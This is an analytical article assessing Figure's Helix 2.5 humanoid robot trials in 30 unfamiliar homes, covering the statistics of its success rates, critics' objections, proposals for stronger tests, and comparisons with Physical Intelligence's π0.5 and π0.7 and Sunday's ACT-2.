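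Figure says, and 极客公园 repeats, that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. This adds only a little information, because even the from-scratch policy would have succeeded at least once in about 21 of the 30 homes if its 8% success rate were the same in every home, with 14 trials in each.

Still, the statement makes very low success rates across many homes unlikely. If Helix 2.5 had succeeded only 10% of the time in ten of the homes, the chance of at least one success in all ten would have been about 7%. At a 20% success rate, the chance would have been about 64%, so the robot could easily have failed four times out of five in ten homes.

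#### One region, rented

All 30 homes were in the Bay Area, and beds differ more between countries than within one region. Many German couples sleep under two separate duvets, so Figure would have to rewrite its rule about the two corners of the blanket before testing there. A Japanese futon lies on the floor at night and goes into a cupboard in the morning. Index contributors come from 108 countries, according to 爱范儿, so the pretraining data may include such bedrooms, but the test provides no evidence that the robot could work in them.

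Rented homes also lack much of what residents leave lying about, such as charging cables, piles of post and half-finished jigsaws. Figure supplied the toys, so most of the mess on the floor was probably there for the robot to pick up, whereas much of the mess in an occupied home is supposed to stay where it is.

Thirty homes are also too few to test the robot properly on unusual furniture. If 5% of homes had bunk beds, a random sample of 30 would include none about 21% of the time. On average, it would include one or two homes with bunk beds. At four or five bed-making trials per home, that gives about seven trials with a bunk bed, too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

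### Ensslen's objection

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded and used to run the motion-control company Synapticon, is now developing humanoid systems himself, so he is not a neutral observer. 极客公园 reports that he welcomed Figure's willingness to publish its success rate but argued that the numbers prove imitation learning, meaning training on recorded behaviour, doesn't generalize. He requires a system to work every time in a new place, so he blames the failures on how Figure trained the robot.

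Whether the robot generalizes depends largely on the definition. Adcock describes generalizing as "doing work in unseen places", which a single success would satisfy, while for Ensslen a single failure is enough to rule it out. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time would both generalize by Adcock's definition, and neither would by Ensslen's, so neither definition is much use to somebody deciding whether to buy one.

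Even by Ensslen's standard, the results don't show that imitation learning is at fault. A robot may fail in a new home because the home is new, or because it drops toys everywhere, including in rooms it trained in. Only the first kind of failure is evidence of poor generalization. Figure's control experiment also weakens his case, because both policies learned by imitation, yet one completed 8% of its trials and the other 56% in the same homes. If more human data can make that much difference, a middling score from one imitation-trained policy is weak evidence about the limits of the method.

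极客公园 raises a more interesting version of the objection, about what happens after a mistake. A conventional robot policy learns which movements go with which images. In a situation its data didn't cover, it may repeat the same movement without understanding why it failed. The article contrasts this with OpenAI's GPT-6, which has changed what some people in the field expect from generalization. When given a task it hasn't specifically trained for, GPT-6 infers the goal from context, tries something, and revises its actions after seeing the result. A critic could therefore say that Helix 2.5 has only learned to imitate across a wider range of situations and will get stuck outside that range.

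The filmed recoveries count against the simplest form of this criticism. But the robot may have learned them by imitation too, and only for mistakes that people commonly make. Footage of the 183 failures would be better evidence. If the robot usually repeated the same bad grasp until time ran out, Ensslen's worry is well founded. If it kept trying new approaches but was too slow, more data or faster movement might be enough.

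### The missing result from familiar homes

It seems more useful to treat generalization as a matter of degree and measure how much a policy's success rate drops between familiar and unfamiliar settings. The published 56% success rate in new homes is compatible with a small drop or a large one. If Helix 2.5 completes 60% of trials in the places that supplied its task-specific data, it loses only about four points in new homes. It would then generalize very well, and its main problem would be reliability, which was the focus of Zhao's criticism. If it completes 95% of trials in the familiar places, it loses 39 points, and Ensslen has a much stronger case.

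The reports of Figure's write-up don't include this drop for Helix 2.5. The comparison with Helix 02 can't replace it, because it combines the effect of new homes with the effect of a new model. Figure may well have a rough estimate of the drop, because its engineers would normally confirm that a checkpoint works at the training sites before taking the robot to new homes.

Because the scoring is all-or-nothing, a single number for the drop in success could also mislead. If success on the toy chore fell from 60% in familiar homes to 40% in new ones, the robot would seem to have lost a third of its ability. But if there were 14 toys and mistakes were independent, its success rate per toy would have fallen only from 96.4% to 93.7%. Figure should report the drop for single items as well as for whole chores.

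### A stronger test

A university group could choose the homes by drawing addresses at random from volunteers in several regions, and reveal each one on the morning of the visit. If the robot can't get through the door or up the stairs, that should count as a failure. Comparing the result with Figure's 56% would give some idea of how much Figure's own choice of homes had helped, though the new regions would also affect the result.

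The group should visit more homes and run fewer trials in each. With one trial of each chore in 140 homes, and the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, 420 trials would give as much information as 350 independent ones, compared with 183 for Figure's 30 homes. The sample would also include about seven homes with bunk beds, if 5% of homes have them.

Trials in occupied rooms could begin with adults going about their evening and later include children and pets, with somebody holding an emergency stop. Running the same chore in the same home with and without the residents would show how much their movement lowers the success rate. Counting safety interventions separately would give a first indication of whether the robot should be near residents at all. The residents' belongings should stay on the floor to show whether the robot tidies away things it should leave alone.

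Testing the same three checkpoints at the training sites, under the same scoring rules, would show how much performance drops in new homes. With 420 trials at the training sites and 420 in new homes, the margin of error on the drop would be about seven points either way, or somewhat more because trials in the same home tend to have similar results. Figure has already run 420 trials with the from-scratch policy, so it could readily run this many again.

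An even better test would vary the home and the objects separately. The robot could fold familiar towels in new homes and new towels in familiar homes. If success fell only when the home changed, Figure would know to collect its task-specific data in more homes rather than with more towels.

To test the robot on an untrained chore, an outsider should pick the chore after Figure has frozen the checkpoint, so that nobody can collect data for it. Carrying shoes to the front door would be a reasonable first choice. Figure would first need one policy that can follow instructions, which probably means fine-tuning a single model on many chores. A second model, fine-tuned in the same way but without Index, should attempt the new chore too. Without that comparison, a success might be due entirely to practice at similar chores.

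Partial credit makes sense because complete successes may be rare at first. Even a modest advantage for the model with Index would show that it had learned something about housework from watching people and could use it without a demonstration of that chore. If neither model made progress, Figure should expect to pay for new recordings each time it adds a chore.

Figure could publish a spreadsheet with one row for every trial, listing the home, the chore, the number of items completed, the time taken and the reason for any failure, with a link to the uncut video. Readers could then see whether the failures came mostly from a few cramped homes or from all of them, and what the robot did after its first mistake. This would be by far the easiest addition, because Figure must already have recorded the outcome of every trial to arrive at 237 out of 420.

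## How the result compares with other robots tested in unfamiliar homes

Other robots had worked in unfamiliar homes before Figure's did. In April 2025, 17 months earlier, Physical Intelligence reported that a wheeled robot had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in. Sunday reported a similar result with its laundry robot in July 2026. Comparing the three results takes care because each company tested its own robot, chose its own chores, and counted success in its own way.

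### Why the percentages can mislead

Physical Intelligence and Figure have both scored robots on making a bed with two pillows. Figure grades the whole bed as a pass or a fail, while Physical Intelligence awards up to five points: one if the blanket covers the sheets, one for each pillow at the head of the bed, one if the blanket is very straight, and one if both pillows lie very neatly.

A robot that scores three points out of five, or 60%, under Physical Intelligence's rules could pass all of Figure's trials or none of them. A robot that always put everything in its place but left it slightly crooked would earn 60% and could pass every trial. Next to Helix 2.5's 67%, that score would make it look like the worse bed-maker, even though it never left a bed unmade. A robot that straightened the blanket perfectly but always left one pillow on the floor would also earn 60%, but it would fail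 every trial.

With one point per toy, Helix 2.5's 40% on the toy chore would become roughly 94%.

Physical Intelligence left out episodes that it cancelled because of robot failures, time limits or other causes, whereas Figure counted trials that ended for time or safety as failures. Leaving out cancelled episodes tends to raise a score, but Physical Intelligence's paper doesn't give the number of them, so the effect could be negligible.

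The number of homes matters too. If one home in ten has a layout the robot can't handle, a random sample of three homes would miss the problem 73% of the time, but a sample of 30 would miss it only 4% of the time.

### From short tasks to whole rooms

Before 2025, most robots tested in unfamiliar places did short tasks. OK-Robot and Robot Utility Models, two academic projects from 2024, tested robots on such tasks in new homes or rooms.

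In its review of earlier research, Physical Intelligence describes two approaches. Some groups built in assumptions about the task, for example by using software that predicts where to grasp an object. Their robots could pick things up in new homes, but the method did not extend easily to the full range of household chores. Other groups trained a network to go straight from camera images to movements, which is known as *end-to-end* learning. Their robots' tasks usually took less than a minute, and success rates were often fairly low. Physical Intelligence was introducing its own improvement, so its summary may be a little ungenerous.

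### π0.5 in three real homes

π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model from April 2025, took on longer jobs. The company ran it on two types of robot, each with two arms, pincers instead of hands, a torso that moved up and down, and a wheeled base that could roll in any direction. The model set targets for all of these 50 times a second. No separate software planned the path or checked for collisions.

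When someone tells the robot to "place the dishes in the sink", π0.5 first writes out the next step, such as "pick up the cup", and then produces about a second of movement towards it. Physical Intelligence found that a version without the written steps did much worse at putting dishes in the sink and items in a drawer. Unlike Helix 2.5, π0.5 handles all its chores with one set of weights, so an instruction is enough to switch the robot from dishes to laundry.

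Like Helix 02, π0.5 started from a vision-language model. Its training included about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including web images, laboratory robots and arms fixed to surfaces in many other homes. These arms were much easier to carry than a complete robot, so Physical Intelligence could collect data in a wider range of homes.

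For the most realistic test, Physical Intelligence took the robots to three real homes and scored three tasks:

- putting four dishes in the sink, with one point for picking up each dish and one for placing it
- putting an item in a drawer, with one point each for picking it up, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer
- putting a piece of clothing in the laundry basket, with up to three points

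Ten trials of each task in each home would make about 90 in all. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The company's videos also show the robot making beds in unfamiliar homes, but the published bed-making scores come from mock bedrooms the company set up for controlled tests. The model hadn't trained in those rooms either.

Physical Intelligence reports that the robots succeeded consistently in each real home and that scores in the mock rooms were representative of those in real ones. The company is more cautious in its announcement, where it says π0.5 "often makes mistakes" in deciding what to do and in moving, and includes videos of failed trials as well as successful ones.

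#### Moving one object at a time

The clearest percentages come from a simpler test in two unfamiliar kitchens. The robot had to move one specified object out of five into a drawer or sink. The correct object was always farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would have chosen it only about 20% of the time.

π0.5 chose correctly in 86% of cases with familiar types of object and completed the move in 83%, according to Physical Intelligence. Both figures were 94% for types absent from its training, such as a funnel and safety goggles. One likely reason the robot unexpectedly did better with unfamiliar objects is that they only had to go into a drawer, while the familiar ones had to go into either a drawer or a sink, so the two sets of trials may not have been equally hard.

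Converting π0.5's 83% into a score for Figure's toy chore shows how uncertain any ranking would be. At 83% per object, a robot would clear all 14 objects only 7% of the time, far below Helix 2.5's 40%. But most of π0.5's failures seem to have come from choosing the wrong object, which wouldn't matter if everything had to go into the basket. When it chose correctly, it completed the move about 96.5% of the time (83 ÷ 86). At that rate, it would clear all 14 objects 61% of the time.

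So the same experiment can make π0.5 look much worse or clearly better than Helix 2.5, depending on the calculation. Neither calculation includes searching a living room for the toys, which would lower both numbers.

### How many homes a robot needs to practise in

Physical Intelligence measured how π0.5 did in unfamiliar rooms compared with familiar ones, the comparison missing from the reports of Figure's test.

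Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model on data from wheeled robots in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. Each version saw the same number of distinct training examples, so any improvement would come from the variety of places rather than the amount of data. The company tested the versions in unfamiliar mock rooms on four chores involving dishes, a drawer, laundry and a bed. The average score generally rose with the number of training places.

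For comparison, the company trained another model on data that included the test rooms, to estimate how well the robot could do in familiar rooms. The version trained in 104 other places did about as well, so the unfamiliar rooms seem to have reduced its performance very little.

"About as well" could still mean a modest drop. The standard test used 40 trials per model, ten for each chore. If scores typically varied by 30 percentage points from trial to trial, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about 13 points. The 30 points are a guess, but a drop of five or ten points could easily have gone unnoticed. Both models may also have had similar weaknesses, such as poor grasping, that had little to do with the room.

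#### Local data without broad training

The same experiment independently supports Figure's emphasis on pretraining. Physical Intelligence trained two more models without the other sources of data, one only on recordings from the test rooms and the other only on recordings from the 104 other places. Both did significantly worse than the models trained on the full mixture, even the one trained on the test rooms, and the gap was particularly large for the other one.

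Figure found the same pattern with a different robot and very different data. Its policy trained from scratch completed only 8% of trials. Both results suggest that a few recordings of the right chore aren't enough on their own, whether they come from the test home or elsewhere.

Some kinds of broad data helped π0.5 more than others. These are the success rates with unfamiliar types of object, as Physical Intelligence reports them:

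| Training data | Success with unfamiliar types of object |
|---|---:|
| Full mixture | 94% |
| Without web data | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 31% |

Recordings from other homes mattered most, even though they came from robot arms that couldn't move around. Web data made no significant difference to the cleaning chores but helped the robot recognise new types of object. Helix 2.5, which Figure trained without a vision-language model, may not have needed knowledge from the web for its chores, because towels and pillows look much alike from home to home. It might need that knowledge to fetch a new type of object, such as safety goggles.

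#### A cheaper way to improve Helix 2.5

π0.5 also suggests an alternative to Figure's plan for a much larger Index. If the task-specific data for Helix 2.5 came from only a few places, collecting it in more homes might raise the success rate sooner than adding human video.

At the $50 an hour assumed earlier for an operator and robot, 400 hours of recordings would cost $20,000, plus rent and travel. A humanoid would cost more, since legs and fingers are harder to control remotely than wheels and pincers. Even ten times as much, $200,000, would be about 1% of the $15 million that Figure had paid to Index contributors by August. If Figure has already collected data in 100 homes, more recordings would help less, and most of the remaining failures probably have other causes.

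### New instructions and new chores

Physical Intelligence has since focused on kinds of unfamiliarity that Figure's test didn't cover. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a model with about 5 billion weights that follows open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. The model can also fold a T-shirt using a type of robot it was never trained to fold laundry with, and it matched skilled operators who were steering that robot through the task for the first time.

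The combination of robot and chore was new, which makes this a stronger kind of transfer than Figure tested. But the model had already learned about folding from other robots, so it didn't invent a way to fold clothes.

π0.7 can even learn from failed attempts. Normally, mixing good and bad recordings is risky because a network may learn an average of them. As Ai and colleagues explain, the company labels recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale from one to five, and any mistakes. The model learns how these labels relate to the robot's movements. When the robot goes to work, its operator can ask for a fast, high-quality performance. The prompt can also include a generated picture of how the scene should look a few moments later, which is useful when words don't specify where to grip a handle.

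Figure could use a similar method on the recordings of its 183 failures. The company would have to label the failed grasps and separate them from the useful parts, since a trial that missed one toy still contains 13 good examples. It would then have to test the new policy in different homes, because the original 30 would no longer be unfamiliar.

A person can coach π0.7 through a completely new job in words. Ai and colleagues give the example of somebody telling the robot each step of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company can then use the coaching to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, so the robot can do the job without help. An owner would find this much easier than steering a robot's arms through hundreds of demonstrations. But the robot still needs a person to explain the job, and it can't work out an unfamiliar appliance alone.

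π0.7 can operate an espresso machine too, which brings it closer to Wozniak's coffee test in one respect. Helix 2.5 handled the unfamiliar house, while π0.7 handled the machine. Neither result covers the whole test.

#### Adapting models for customers

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a trial service in October that lets developers upload their own data, fine-tune the company's latest models and use them to control their robots. The company says starting from a general model greatly reduces the data and effort needed for a new task, place or robot.

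So its customers can still expect to collect some data, the step that Figure hopes to skip in each new home.

Physical Intelligence also points developers to a public code repository for π0 and π0.5. Other laboratories can use it to try π0.5 in homes the company didn't choose, though they would need a suitable robot and might have to fine-tune the model for it.

### Is Figure's claim to be first correct?

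The table compares Figure's test with those of π0.5 and Sunday's laundry model, ACT-2, using the results for real homes where possible.

| | π0.5 | ACT-2 | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Robot | Two arms on a wheeled base | Wheeled home robot | Walking humanoid |
| Unfamiliar real homes | 3 | Number not given | 30 |
| Scored chores | Dishes, drawer, laundry basket | Folding and stacking clothes | Toys, towels, bed |
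| Attempts | About 90 | 785 garments | 420 whole chores |
| Credit | Points for each step | Pass or fail for each garment | Pass or fail for the whole chore |
| Time limits | Some timed-out trials left out | Folds over three minutes could pass | Timed-out trials failed |
| Published result | Consistent success; 83% in the separate test with single objects | 99.1% | 56% |

According to 智东西, Figure calls Helix 2.5 the first demonstration at this scale of a humanoid generalizing whole-body behaviour zero-shot. Much of what the robot did was not new. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had already worked in unfamiliar homes and made beds. Its longest cleaning jobs took 10 to 15 minutes, about as long as Figure allowed for the toy task. In 2025, Physical Intelligence also claimed to be first, with an end-to-end system doing long, dexterous jobs in entirely new homes.

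Sunday, too, had already taken a robot pretrained on human data into unfamiliar homes, though on wheels.

#### What "whole-body" adds

Figure uses "whole-body" to mean control of every joint. π0.5 also controls all of its robot's moving parts together, so the term doesn't fully distinguish the two systems. But 18 or 19 numbers are enough to describe the movements of π0.5's robot, and π0.5 doesn't have to keep it upright on two feet.

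The real difference is therefore the humanoid body. Helix 2.5 had to control walking, balance and hands with fingers in unfamiliar rooms. A 56% success rate under those conditions is more impressive as robotics than the same rate for a robot on wheels, although the distinction matters little to someone who just wants the bed made.

智东西 also attributes to Figure the broader claim that Helix 2.5 was the first model to do complex work autonomously in homes with objects it had never encountered. If the claim covers all robots, it is false, because π0.5 did this earlier. Figure probably meant only whole-body work by humanoids, which is the subject of the surrounding text.

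#### What "at this scale" adds

Figure tested its robot in ten times as many real homes as Physical Intelligence used for π0.5, and ran nearly five times as many trials. It also published counts for every chore, scored under a demanding rule. An owner can learn more from this than from a few successful videos. The larger number of homes may be the most useful advance over π0.5's test.

However, the words "at this scale" make Figure's claim to be first hard to disprove. If another company had taken a humanoid into five unfamiliar homes in 2025, Figure could still say that it was first to do so in 30. The result is clearly new compared with π0.5 and ACT-2, but those were tested on wheeled robots, so the comparison can't establish that no other humanoid maker, such as 1X, did it earlier.

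#### Whether the chores needed legs

Figure says that wheels need open floor, according to Tencent Technology (腾讯科技). That is plausible, but wheeled robots have already made beds and picked clothes up off the floor. Climbing stairs would be the most obvious reason to prefer legs, but Figure's three chores didn't require it.

Testing a wheeled robot in the same 30 homes would show how much the legs helped. If it could reach both sides of the bed in 28 homes, a family might reasonably choose wheels for their stability. If it got stuck in ten homes, Figure would have good evidence for a humanoid, even if the wheeled robot folded towels more reliably in the other 20.
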